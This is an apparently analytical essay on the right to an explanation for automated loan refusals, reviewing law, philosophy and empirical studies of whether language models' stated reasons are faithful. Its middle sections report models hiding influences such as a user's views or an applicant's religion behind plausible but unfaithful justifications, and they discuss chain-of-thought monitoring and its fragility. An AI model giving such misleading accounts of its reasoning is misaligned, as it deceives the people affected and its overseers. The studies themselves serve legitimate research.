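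Górski believes current law, read broadly, already requires justification. The credit directive requires the lender to explain the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic. Under the European data protection authorities' guidelines, organisations should explain why they consider certain categories of data pertinent, and Berlin's authority has gone further by requiring a justification of the decision. The guidelines support his reading better than the directive does, because a lender could describe how the processing affected its decision without defending its rules. Górski also wants applicants to keep technical explanations, so the right he describes covers both.

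Engelfriet (2025), in *An Uninterpretable Right*, sees a basic mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. A legal explanation presupposes that people can understand what caused a decision and justify it by a norm, and most machine learning systems cannot meaningfully provide either. Engelfriet argues that counterfactual explanations do not solve this problem, even though the CJEU suggested one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In the loan case, "You would have got the loan with less debt" and "You would have got the loan with better spelling" may both be true counterfactual explanations, but only the first points to a respectable ground for refusal.

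The claim about causes seems too strong, since a lender can learn something about what affects its model by running altered files through it. The claim about norms is harder to answer, because running more files can't show that a factor should count. *An Uninterpretable Right* proposes a four-part framework, the "legitimacy bridge", for judging whether an explanation is legally adequate, and accepts that technical explanations can still help people audit a system.

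### What giving reasons does for people

Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, ask why the law requires people to give reasons. One answer is that people who must explain themselves tend to make better decisions. Giving reasons also shows respect for the person affected, by treating her as someone who can understand and respond, and helps her contest the decision. Finally, it strengthens the authority of the decision-making system by making it more accountable, giving it legitimacy and guiding people in future cases.

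Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that explanations generated by software do little for the decision-maker or the person affected. The prospect of criticism does not make a model more careful, and it is doubtful whether a machine can show respect for anyone. But such explanations are very good at strengthening the system's authority, because they can make people trust it even when it has none of the qualities that would make it trustworthy. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues therefore urge regulators to reconsider the right to an explanation of AI systems.

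Abolishing the right would be an odd response in the loan case, where the lender still employs people who care what others think of their decisions. A loan officer who has to write and sign her own reasons may notice that she has none, and change her mind. If she copies the model's paragraph instead, this benefit disappears, and the applicant receives a letter that looks as if someone had thought about the case when nobody had.

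### Reasons that both sides could accept

A lender may sincerely believe in its reasons and still fail to convince the applicant. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, imagines a bank that defends an automated refusal by citing its model's past success, the scientific rigour of a psychometric test or even divine providence. The applicant could reject any of these. If the bank's standards always prevail, accountability becomes a formality that always approves the system, but if the applicant's do, she can veto even an accurate and responsible one.

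Binns looks for a solution in public reason, an idea from political philosophy associated with John Rawls. It requires those who impose rules on others to justify those rules by principles that all reasonable people could accept. In an example from the philosopher David Estlund, even if the Pope knew God's will directly, it would still be wrong to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Philosophers usually apply public reason to the state, but Binns extends it to organisations that make decisions with algorithms, covering both their moral standards and their standards of evidence.

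This would make some predictive factors hard to defend. Online lenders have treated how fast people scroll through a website, and whether they use capital letters correctly, as signs of creditworthiness. Binns says that reasonable people may disagree about whether a mere correlation is a fair ground for a decision, and gives the example of car insurance. Women may on average drive more responsibly, but being a woman does not cause responsible driving. The lender could easily defend counting the applicant's debts, because anyone can see that repayments have to come out of income. It probably could not defend counting her use of capital letters. Her five months in a job fall somewhere in between, and the lender would have to argue for counting them.

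Public reason also limits what applicants can demand. An applicant who benefited from a landlord's preference for her religion has no valid complaint when a new scoring system removes that advantage.

Binns argues that companies should have to justify their systems even where discrimination and credit law already applies, because legislators cannot foresee every system and a company may discover that it is breaking the law only when it has to spell out its goals and limits. These are good reasons to ask for justifications, but they don't establish which ones to accept. Binns deliberately leaves the content of the shared principles open, and he expects private companies to face looser demands than elected governments. Public reason may rule out refusing people for their religion, but it won't determine whether the lender should require six months in a job or three.

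### Governing a model that nobody can explain

Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, treat opacity as something institutions can govern. They argue that organisations should remove accidental opacity, such as that caused by poor documentation or unclear wording, and limit where they use models whose opacity is intrinsic. Where these measures are not enough, trust has to rest on outside oversight and on ways for people to challenge decisions.

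One of their scenarios involves a group of banks that uses a deep learning model to decide loan applications. The banks try SHAP and counterfactuals, but similar applicants get very different explanations. Marginalised applicants do worse, and nobody can trace this to a single variable. The regulator then requires:

- public reports on differences in approval rates between protected groups
- an ethics board, shared by the banks, that can investigate the model's behaviour
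- an ombudsperson to whom applicants can take a refusal
- regular audits that use synthetic data to look for bias and changes in the model's decisions
- recertification before the banks update the model

If these bodies keep finding unfairness, the banks have to retrain or redesign the model. The paper's title is therefore misleading, since Herrera and Calderón want to remove much of the opacity and tolerate the rest only under certain conditions.

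These measures provide much of what a technical explanation leaves out, including forums that can question the banks and a regulator that can impose consequences. But they don't justify any particular refusal. An applicant who goes to the ombudsperson has to argue that something was wrong with the decision, and the ombudsperson needs a standard for judging it. Herrera and Calderón compare trust in AI to trust in vaccines, which people accept without understanding the biochemistry. But a vaccine, unlike a refusal, is meant to benefit the person who receives it. Herrera and Calderón also acknowledge that their framework is conceptual and not yet fully operational, so the scenario illustrates the idea but doesn't show that it would work.

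### A procedure for people who disagree

Norman Daniels and James Sabin's "accountability for reasonableness" is the most detailed procedure for making such decisions legitimate. They designed it for healthcare, where insurers and public services cannot pay for every treatment. Fair-minded people disagree about priorities, such as whether to treat the sickest patients first or those who would benefit most. Daniels and Sabin therefore set conditions for how an organisation reaches its decision. *Priority setting for new technologies in medicine* lists four: publicity, relevance, appeals and enforcement.

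Publicity means everyone can find out what the limits are and why they exist. The lender would publish its six-month rule with the default figures behind it, instead of revealing the rule to one refused applicant at a time. People could then see that waiting a month before applying might help. The lender may worry that applicants will exploit what it publishes. They can't easily fake six months of payslips, but they can get help with a letter. If that help would change the decision, the lender should ask why the letter's style affects it.

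Relevance means the reasons rest on information and principles that fair-minded people can accept as relevant to meeting varied needs with limited resources. This condition is the hardest to transfer to lending. In a public health service, money saved on one patient can pay for another's treatment, and the refused patient may need that service next year. The applicant doesn't belong to a scheme like this, and the money saved by refusing her may go to shareholders. Still, the lender could point out that defaults make loans more expensive for other borrowers, and that a loan she can't repay would harm her. It would struggle to defend a rule against lending to people who tend to repay early, even if they are less profitable.

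The appeals condition requires a way to challenge decisions and revise them in light of new evidence or arguments. The applicant could have her debt figure corrected. She could also accept every figure and argue that the six-month rule should not cover people who have moved to permanent jobs. A review that only corrects facts would not let her make this argument. If the lender accepts her argument, other people it refused under the same rule have a claim to be reconsidered.

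Enforcement means that the organisation or a public regulator makes sure the other three conditions hold. For example, the financial supervisor could sample refusals every quarter and check that each was based on a published ground. Without enforcement, the lender could publish good rules and ignore them.

Meeting all four conditions would not prove that the six-month rule is fair. People may agree that job history is relevant and still think three months would be enough. The procedure gives them a reason to accept a decision they disagree with, and a way to reopen it later. It does not settle who should take part in writing the rules.

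### When the reasons come afterwards

The lender could meet all of these conditions even if some other factor determined who got a loan. Suppose 200 applicants have spent less than six months in their job, and half of them mention an illness in their letters. The rule allows the lender to refuse any of them but doesn't require it to. The lender follows the model and refuses 60 of the 100 who mention an illness and 30 of the 100 who don't. All 90 refusals have a valid published ground, so anyone who reads them one at a time will find nothing wrong.

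Language models make the problem worse because they can produce a plausible justification for almost any decision with almost no effort. Górski concedes that they could write "seemingly convincing" justifications and that they sometimes present false information as fact. He hopes to support them with logical rules that express expert knowledge of credit scoring, and is still researching this. Such rules might stop a model from citing a ground that does not exist, but it would be much harder to stop it from citing a real ground that had no influence on the decision.

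Those who defend justification can point out that courts face the same difficulty, since nobody can observe a judge's motives. Courts partly deal with it by requiring judges to apply their reasons consistently across similar cases. Likewise, if the lender refuses this applicant because of five months in a job, it must be able to say why it lent to others with five months. The difference between 60 and 30 refusals per 100 would expose the problem without anyone examining the model's internal computation, but a comparison between groups would miss an odd phrase that affected a single application.

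The comparison with judges also assumes that the person who writes the reasons can still change the result. A judge may find while drafting that her argument doesn't hold and decide the other way. A loan officer who has to justify a final refusal can only look for the best available excuse. To get any benefit from the exercise, the lender should have the officer write her reasons before she sees the model's recommendation, or at least let her reverse it when she can't find good reasons for it.

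Even then, a good justification might not satisfy the law. US lenders must state the factors they actually considered, and the CJEU requires an account of the principles actually applied. A justification that played no part in the decision would meet neither requirement.

### When the lender does not know the grounds

It is also doubtful whether the lender can justify a refusal without knowing what it was based on. Binns accepts that it may be unable to, and counts this against the lender. If the lender can say only that a neural network produced the decision, people may conclude that its justification "fails by default". He cites Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who suggest that when even people with a total view of a system can't describe its failures and successes, the question may be whether anyone should build it. Binns's answer is consistent, but in such cases it leads to the same result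 as Rudin's proposal to keep black boxes out of high-stakes decisions.

Binns adds that an organisation can account for a system's goals without knowing how the system reaches each output. The lender can say, for example, whether it told the model to identify people likely to default or people likely to be unprofitable. That would help the public judge whether the lender should use the model, but it would not justify refusing this applicant.

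A more promising reply is that the lender needs to know the grounds of its own decision, which can differ from those of the model's recommendation. US courts accepted a version of this in *Loomis*, a case about COMPAS. According to Górski, they tolerated the algorithm's secrecy because the decision had a separate rationale. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials had no separate rationale. They relied on opaque risk assessments because, in the phrase Górski quotes, the "computer said so", and families suffered discrimination.

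In the loan case, a separate rationale works well if the lender's rules determine the decision. If the lender refuses everyone with less than six months in a job, the officer can check the applicant's start date and give a complete justification, but then she didn't need the model's recommendation. If the rules leave her a choice, she can show that they permitted refusal, but she may be unable to say why she refused this applicant and approved another with the same debts and job history. If only the model's recommendations differed, the real reason for treating the two applicants differently is whatever led the model to make different recommendations, and nobody knows what that was.

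A lender that can't give reasons for a decision also can't defend its method the way a school can defend a lottery for places. Parents accept these lotteries because every child has the same chance, even though nobody can give a reason why one child won and another lost. The lender's model gives applicants different chances for reasons the lender can't state.

The lender must then rely on officers whose own reasons are strong enough to decide the case without the model's recommendation. The model could still find missing documents, add up repayments or pick out files for a second look. But an officer with forty files to finish by evening will be tempted to take her reasons from the model's paragraph. If she does, the lender's justification will be only as reliable as that paragraph.

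## Do a model's stated reasons report what produced its answer?

The lender could most easily meet a duty to explain by sending the applicant the paragraph that the model wrote about her. The model already writes one for every refusal, and anyone can understand it. It would count as an explanation only if it were faithful, meaning that her debts and her five months in the job actually led the model to produce "refuse".

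Many recent models first write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that can run to several pages, and then give an answer with a short statement of reasons. The lender would normally send the applicant only the short statement. Most research on faithfulness has examined the chain of thought, so its results may not apply to the statement she would read.

### Planting a cue and looking for it in the reasoning

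Researchers can't look up a model's true reasons and compare them with its stated ones, so they set up cases in which they know one thing that influenced the answer. They ask a question, ask it again with a cue that should make no difference, and select the cases in which the model switched to the answer the cue favoured. Then they check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions the cue.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues made this test well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave the model several solved examples with the options arranged so that the right answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose (A) more often on new questions, and wrote arguments for it that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

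In the newest large test, from August 2026, Gema, Rajani and colleagues gave 15 open-weight models from eight families cues about the user's own views (*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*). In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also sees something that reveals whether the user is liberal or conservative. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in a document that the software had retrieved, and it either stated the user's views or left the model to infer them, for instance from emails or browsing history. For answers that matched the user's views, the researchers counted how often the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer.

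For every model, this decision appeared less often in the chain of thought when the information came from a document rather than a message, and when the model had to infer the user's views. The difference between message and document ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. A loan file resembles both conditions because it consists of documents, and much of what might sway a model, such as the tone of a letter or a hint of illness, is only implied.

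The lender can't rely on an instruction to fix this. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and say how it had shaped the answer, the gap between message and document narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about information in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help either.

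Gema and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to pick out tailored answers. Given one tailored and one untailored answer, it would pick the tailored one about 72% of the time, versus 50% by guessing. Letting it read the chain of thought as well as the answer raised this by one or two percentage points when the user's views were in the message, and made no detectable difference when they were in a document.

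The measure is strict, because a chain of thought that mentions the user's views without stating that the model decided to follow them counts as a failure. Some failures may also be coincidences. Each question had only two sides, so an answer could match the user's views even if the model had not used them, leaving no decision to report. Answers matched least often when the views were implied in a document (43%) and most often when the message stated them (58%), so coincidence may account for part of the difference.

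### A loan decision that turned on religion

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran a test much closer to the applicant's case. They had seven language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. Another model proposed features that might sway the decisions, and software wrote two versions of each application that differed in one of these features. The researchers reported a feature as a hidden influence if it shifted approvals by more than chance would explain and the models cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision flipped.

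| Feature | Rise in approval rate (percentage points) | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant is a woman | 1.5 to 2.8 | Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B |
| Proficient English | 2.1 to 4.8 | Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| A formal tone | 3.3 to 4.4 | Gemma 3 12B and 27B |
| Minority ethnicity | 2.0 to 6.0 | QwQ-32B, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Minority religion | 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 |

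Researchers found similar hidden influences in hiring and university admissions. The models are older than current ones and the effects are small, but a preference for formal tone could have counted against the applicant's clumsy letter.

One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other. Its stated reason for the refusal was that the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable concern, and its stated reason for the approval was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation cited religion. Anyone who received the refusal would have seen a reasonable-sounding explanation based on correct figures and had no cause to suspect another reason.

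A single pair like this is weaker evidence than it looks. Claude cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped, but the published effect size and significance level imply roughly 350 flips, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If the 130 were due to chance, chance probably produced about as many in the other direction, and religion decided only around 90 cases. Perfectly faithful reasoning would then cite religion in only about a quarter of the flips. That excess of 90 is still too large for chance to explain, and Claude cited religion too rarely to account for all of it. So religion must have decided dozens of cases without appearing among the stated reasons, although nobody can tell which ones.

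Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details much more often than the other models. In its loan decisions, it described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Neither mentioning a factor nor denying its influence proves whether it affected the decision.

### Why the published rates differ so much

In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 by adding six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions, including a user's suggested answer and information the model was apparently not supposed to have. Richard Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so length is not a sign that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

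Young tested 12 open-weight models with the same kinds of hints, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Depending on the model, they acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that had changed their answers. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than size did. The rate also varied by kind of hint, at only 35.5% for hints that worked through consistency and 53.9% for those that appealed to the user's opinion.

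Some of the variation comes from how cases are classified, because someone has to decide whether a passing remark counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The lender would therefore be mistaken to quote any of these figures as the probability that the applicant's paragraph is faithful.

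Young also used a keyword search, which found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. A keyword search is crude, and short answers naturally leave things out. But this result matters more to the applicant than the previous one, because the lender sends her the final answer, which may omit what mattered even when the chain of thought mentions it.

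*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, a paper from March 2026, describes a more direct way to test the final answer. The researchers insert a sentence into the chain of thought, such as a reason for leaving Einstein out of the answer. Some of these reasons sound sensible, while others express hatred of humans. The researchers then test whether the model reports that the inserted text affected its answer. As the title indicates, models tend not to report this.

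The drawback of planted cues is that ordinary applications don't contain them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and a different group of colleagues instead asked models ordinary questions comparing two things, then asked each question again with the two swapped. Some models answered "yes" both times, which can't be right, and gave a coherent argument for each answer. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

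The same Claude model did very badly on Anthropic's hint test and almost perfectly on the swapped questions. These results are compatible because the swapped questions reveal only reasoning that contradicts itself. A model that consistently marked applicants down for informal letters but consistently cited their debts as the reason would pass.

### A correct sum and the wrong account of it

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey and colleagues, provides the clearest example. It used circuit tracing to follow how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the total, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

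The schoolbook account is a good justification of the answer, since anyone can use it to check that 95 is right, but it is false as an explanation of how the model got there. The model presumably learned to describe addition from texts in which people describe it, and separately learned to add by whatever means predicted the right token. It could likewise have learned to talk about lending separately from learning to judge loan files.

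Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, found a similar split when language models tried to improve how a compiler translates computer programs. Their changes worked more often than their explanations for the changes were correct, by 31 percentage points. When the models tuned the settings of a learning algorithm, where they could observe more of what was happening, the gap reversed. They often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks. These models were explaining compilers and algorithms rather than themselves, but the applicant is in a similar position because she can judge the paragraph by little except its coherence.

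### Whether such texts are explanations at all

Some researchers think that even testing these texts for faithfulness wrongly treats them as explanations. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that when someone asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again and predicts more text, without examining how it produced the output. An explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the model's parameters, training data or internal activity, and if the model has no access to these, its text can't report them. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe.

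He gives the example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and the reply was yes. The lawyer had treated a second output as independent evidence about the first. A loan officer who asks the model "Are you sure it was her debts?" would make the same mistake.

Part of Sarkar's argument goes too far. Attention lets the model draw on its earlier calculations while it writes its reasons, so the reasons could reflect those calculations, although in the addition example they did not. Sarkar also counts LIME and SHAP as genuine explanations of mechanism, but both can work entirely from inputs and outputs. If they qualify because their results depend on the model's behaviour, then a text that reliably matched that behaviour should qualify too, and researchers can test for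 such a match.

Barez and colleagues make a more moderate claim in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025). They accept that a model's written reasoning can be useful, but say nobody should treat it as an account of the model's decision without separately checking that the stated steps caused the answer. One reason for doubt is that a model carries out many calculations in parallel, while its text presents a single line of argument.

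*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls it unlikely that self-explanations come from real introspection, but also argues that existing methods for measuring faithfulness don't suit them. Many of these methods delete or alter words and check whether the output changes. Because a language model's output varies from run to run anyway, the edit may not be what changed the answer, and the lender should be wary of any study that relied on single runs.

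### Whether the reasons help to predict the next decision

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from a different kind of test, used in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). The test assumes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If the model says it refused the applicant because of her debts, the observer should expect a different result for someone with lower debts and the same result for someone with a different employer.

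In their experiment, a model answers a question about a person, for instance whether a patient has heart disease or whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and explains its answer. An observer then predicts the model's answer for a similar person who differs in one or two respects, first without seeing the explanation and then with it. The score is

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

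where Acc is the share of correct predictions and NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. Suppose the observer is right about 70 of 100 people without the explanation and about 80 with it. The explanation has then removed 10 of 30 errors, for a score of 33%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model's explanations helped an observer predict its answers, with scores from 11% to about 37%. Chains of thought led to the same conclusion. Random variation in the models' answers explained only part of why scores fell short of 100%. For Gemma 3 27B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 91%, while one using its explanations scored about 35%.

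The explanations were also sometimes badly wrong. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all the observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

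To test whether the models had special knowledge of themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher. This counts against the claim that self-explanations can't contain any information about the model, but it doesn't prove introspection. The same training shapes both a model's decisions and its explanations, so the two might agree without the model examining its own calculations.

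The replacement explanations still scored roughly nine-tenths as high as the models' own. In the GPT-5 family, for instance, they scored 31.7%, compared with 35.9%. Most of the benefit therefore came from a sensible guess about which facts matter, which any competent model could make. An experienced loan officer who had never seen the model at work could probably make a similar guess about why the applicant was refused.

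The observers in this experiment were language models, so the results don't establish how much the explanations would help people. The cases were short descriptions based on tables, with no letters or bank statements. Mayne and colleagues also point out that they measured an average, which may not be enough where safety depends on the worst cases. An average is also of limited use to the applicant, who needs to know whether the one explanation they received is true.

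Older and smaller models did worse on loan data. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, asked four of them whether each of 12 numerical features would have a positive, negative or neutral effect, and compared the answers with the effects that SHAP measured in the models' own predictions. The answers matched SHAP for 25% to 67% of the features, depending on the model and the wording, compared with 33% expected from guessing. However, the question was about a feature's effect "on the classification task", which could refer to loans in general rather than the model's own predictions. SHAP can also get the direction of an effect wrong, as Bilodeau and colleagues showed.

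The lender might instead ask the model what would have changed its answer, and pass that on as the counterfactual explanation the CJEU suggested. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes how to check such a statement by making the change and seeing whether the model's answer flips. Arcuschin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models often failed to find the smallest change, altering either far too much or too little to flip the answer. If the model says €3,000 less debt would have been enough, the lender should run the altered file through the model before telling the applicant.

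### When the model has to write its reasoning down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) gives a reason to expect the chain of thought to reveal more of a model's reasoning on hard problems. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can complete before it writes the next token. If a problem takes enough steps, the model must store intermediate results in the text and read them back. The text is then part of the process that produces the answer, so a person who reads it sees some of the reasoning the model actually used.

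The argument fits some parts of the loan officer's task. If the model has to add up three months of repayments and divide them by the applicant's income, it probably needs the figures it writes down. The lender can test this by changing a figure in the chain of thought and letting the model continue from there. If the recommendation never changes, the model probably didn't use the calculation. Researchers at Anthropic ran similar tests in 2023, cutting chains of thought short and inserting mistakes into them. According to Young, the answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others.

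The argument doesn't cover the influences that should worry the applicant most. An informal letter or a foreign name can affect a model's answer without several steps of reasoning, so the effect need not appear in its chain of thought. As Arcuschin and colleagues put it, a chain of thought may be necessary for solving a task without containing everything the model uses. The arithmetic reported for her file could therefore be faithful even if the final judgement rests on something else.

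Korbak and colleagues also had a different purpose, which was for developers to detect dangerous behaviour by reading chains of thought. Catching even some of that behaviour is useful. But a loan applicant needs the reasons for her own refusal, and it doesn't help her that the lender would have noticed the problem in another applicant's file.

The method may not last even as a safety measure. The 2025 paper, which several OpenAI researchers co-wrote according to Gizmodo, called the opportunity "fragile". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) said that the reasoning of the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

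### What the lender may tell the applicant

The lender can truthfully pass on the model's reasons if it describes them as what the model wrote, but it needs other evidence to make claims about what caused the recommendation.

| What the lender might write | What it would need to know |
|---|---|
| "The model recommended refusal and cited your debts and your time in the job." | That this is what the stored output contains |
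| "Your debts contributed to the recommendation." | That lower debts in an otherwise consistent file lead to clearly more approvals over many runs |
| "Your debts were the main reason." | That no other factor mattered more, including any that its staff haven't thought of |
| "Your letter played no part." | That different letters with the same facts make no difference; the model's silence about the letter is not enough |
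| "We refused because our rules require six months in a job." | That an officer applied this rule, and would have refused her without the recommendation |

Sarkar suggests that a model asked for an explanation should respond with a disclaimer that it can't explain its own behaviour but can offer arguments for and against its answer. This would suit the loan officer, who could use the arguments to reconsider the case, but it would do little for the applicant. If the lender sent her only the paragraph with such a disclaimer, it would be admitting that it hadn't given her an explanation.

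The lender's staff should still read the chain of thought if the provider lets them see it. If they find a claim there that the applicant's employer has a bad reputation, they have good reason to test whether the employer's name affects recommendations. They learn very little from finding no mention of the employer.

Even an unfaithful paragraph may help the applicant spot a wrong debt figure. But she may also take it as advice. She could spend a year paying off €3,000, apply again with the same letter, and be refused for the reason the paragraph left out.

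## Do explanations help people find and correct wrong decisions?

Suppose the lender has run the tests and can truthfully tell the applicant that the model would probably have recommended approval with €3,000 less debt. If she accepts the refusal, she can pay off €3,000 and apply again. Researchers call this kind of help recourse. If she thinks the refusal was a mistake, she wants to contest it and have the lender reverse it now. The CJEU treated contestation as the main purpose of the GDPR's right to an explanation. The lender's statement may help her with recourse but be useless for contestation, because it gives her no reason to think the lender was wrong.

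### What people need explanations for

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) bases the right on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. People can't realistically avoid institutions that have great power over them, such as employers, welfare offices and banks, so they need to be able to influence the rules, plan around them and get mistakes corrected. To plan, they need causal explanations of what people generally have to do to get the result they want. To get mistakes corrected, they need to know the rule and the main reasons for applying it, which is close to a justification.

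One objection to requiring explanations is that people need only evidence of wrongdoing, which is easier to provide. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, was able to file a discrimination complaint even though the employers had explained nothing. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family and would not have realised what the score meant. They need to know why the employer considers the test relevant before they can dispute it.

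She wants institutions to explain their rules in general terms and to provide free experts, such as caseworkers, who help people use them. She doesn't ask for a detailed account of every decision, which would be expensive and hard to read. An Australian system for detecting welfare fraud, for example, assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year. Seasonal workers who knew this could see why their debt notices were wrong, even without knowing how the system had handled their own cases.

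That worked because the Australian system followed a simple rule. For complex models, Vredenburgh suggests fitting simpler rules to the outputs. Rudin criticises this method because the rules will be wrong for some people. Vredenburgh accepts that it may not be possible to summarise some systems accurately. If such a system distributes harms or entitlements and the stakes are high, she would rule it out unless people can learn how to meet its criteria. She treats credit as an entitlement when discussing US law, so her argument may rule out the lender's model.

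*No right to an explanation*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, denies that there is such a right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. But even if the applicant has the right, it helps her contest the refusal only if an explanation can reveal a mistake.

### When a refusal is wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, begin by defining a wrong decision. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. The lender can't know y in advance, so it lends if the probability of repayment is above some threshold τ. The lender in the running case breaks even if about 91% of borrowers repay, so τ could be 0.91. This gives three decisions, where 1 means approval and 0 means refusal:

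$$d^*=y \qquad d(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p(x)>\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \hat d(\tilde x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat p(\tilde x)>\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here x is the applicant's true data, and p(x) is the actual probability that someone with those data repays. The lender has only x̃, its possibly mistaken record of her data, and the model's estimate p̂. The lender's actual decision is d̂(x̃).

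- The decision is **normatively contestable** if d̂(x̃) differs from d*. For a refusal, this means that she would in fact have repaid.
- It is **epistemically contestable** if d̂(x̃) differs from d(x). For a refusal, this means that her true data, correctly assessed, would have put her above the threshold.

Suppose 95% of people with a loan applicant's data repay, which meets the lender's cutoff, but the model puts her chance at 85% and the lender refuses her. The refusal is epistemically contestable because the model's estimate is wrong, even if she would later have lost her job and defaulted. If only 88% of people with her data repay, and the cutoff is higher than that, refusing all of them is correct by the lender's own standard but normatively wrong for the 88 in every 100 who would have repaid.

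Both definitions use the lender's own aims as the standard. This helps in negotiation, because the lender can hardly object to lending to people who meet it. But the definitions don't help an applicant who thinks the threshold is too high or that an accurate prediction is discriminatory. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside such ethical objections.

### Errors near the applicant's case

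Some legal scholars hope that people can find mistakes by comparing an explanation with common sense. For example, a rejected loan applicant may learn from an explanation that the lender would have approved someone almost identical to her, and reasonably think that it should have approved her too. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if her intuition is correct, its conflict with the explanation shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near her case.

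One of their counterexamples can be applied to loans. Each applicant has a score from 0 to 100, which equals the true percentage chance that she will repay. The lender wants to approve people with scores above 50, but its model estimates the chance of repayment incorrectly. It doubles scores below 50, and as scores rise from 50 to 100, its estimate falls steadily from 100 to 0. The model therefore approves people with scores between 25 and 75. It refuses an applicant with a score of 20, and a counterfactual shows that it would have approved her at 26. She is right that the model treats two very similar people inconsistently, but her refusal is correct and the mistake is approving people at 26.

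A feature attribution can mislead similarly. For an applicant with a score of 60, LIME would show, absurdly, that a higher score counts against her. The model's estimates are wrong, but it correctly approves her and everyone with a slightly higher or lower score. Freiesleben and colleagues trust Shapley values even less for this purpose because they depend on distant cases.

These single-feature toy models were built to show what does not follow logically. In practice, an error close to the applicant's case still gives a careful lender good reason to look at her case again, but it doesn't entitle her to a reversal.

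### Evidence that could reverse the refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify overturning a decision.

| Evidence | In the loan case | What the lender would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input values | The debt figure includes a loan that she paid off in the spring, and the model approves the corrected file | The data it used and a way to test corrections |
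| Neglected overruling evidence | A document that the model never saw shows that her new job is permanent | A way to submit the document and someone to assess it |
| Predictive multiplicity | Equally good versions of the system disagree about her | The recommendations of the other versions |

When the input values are wrong, the argument depends on the model judging correct data correctly. The lender could reject the conclusion only by questioning its own model. With a language model, the lender would also have to run both versions of the file several times.

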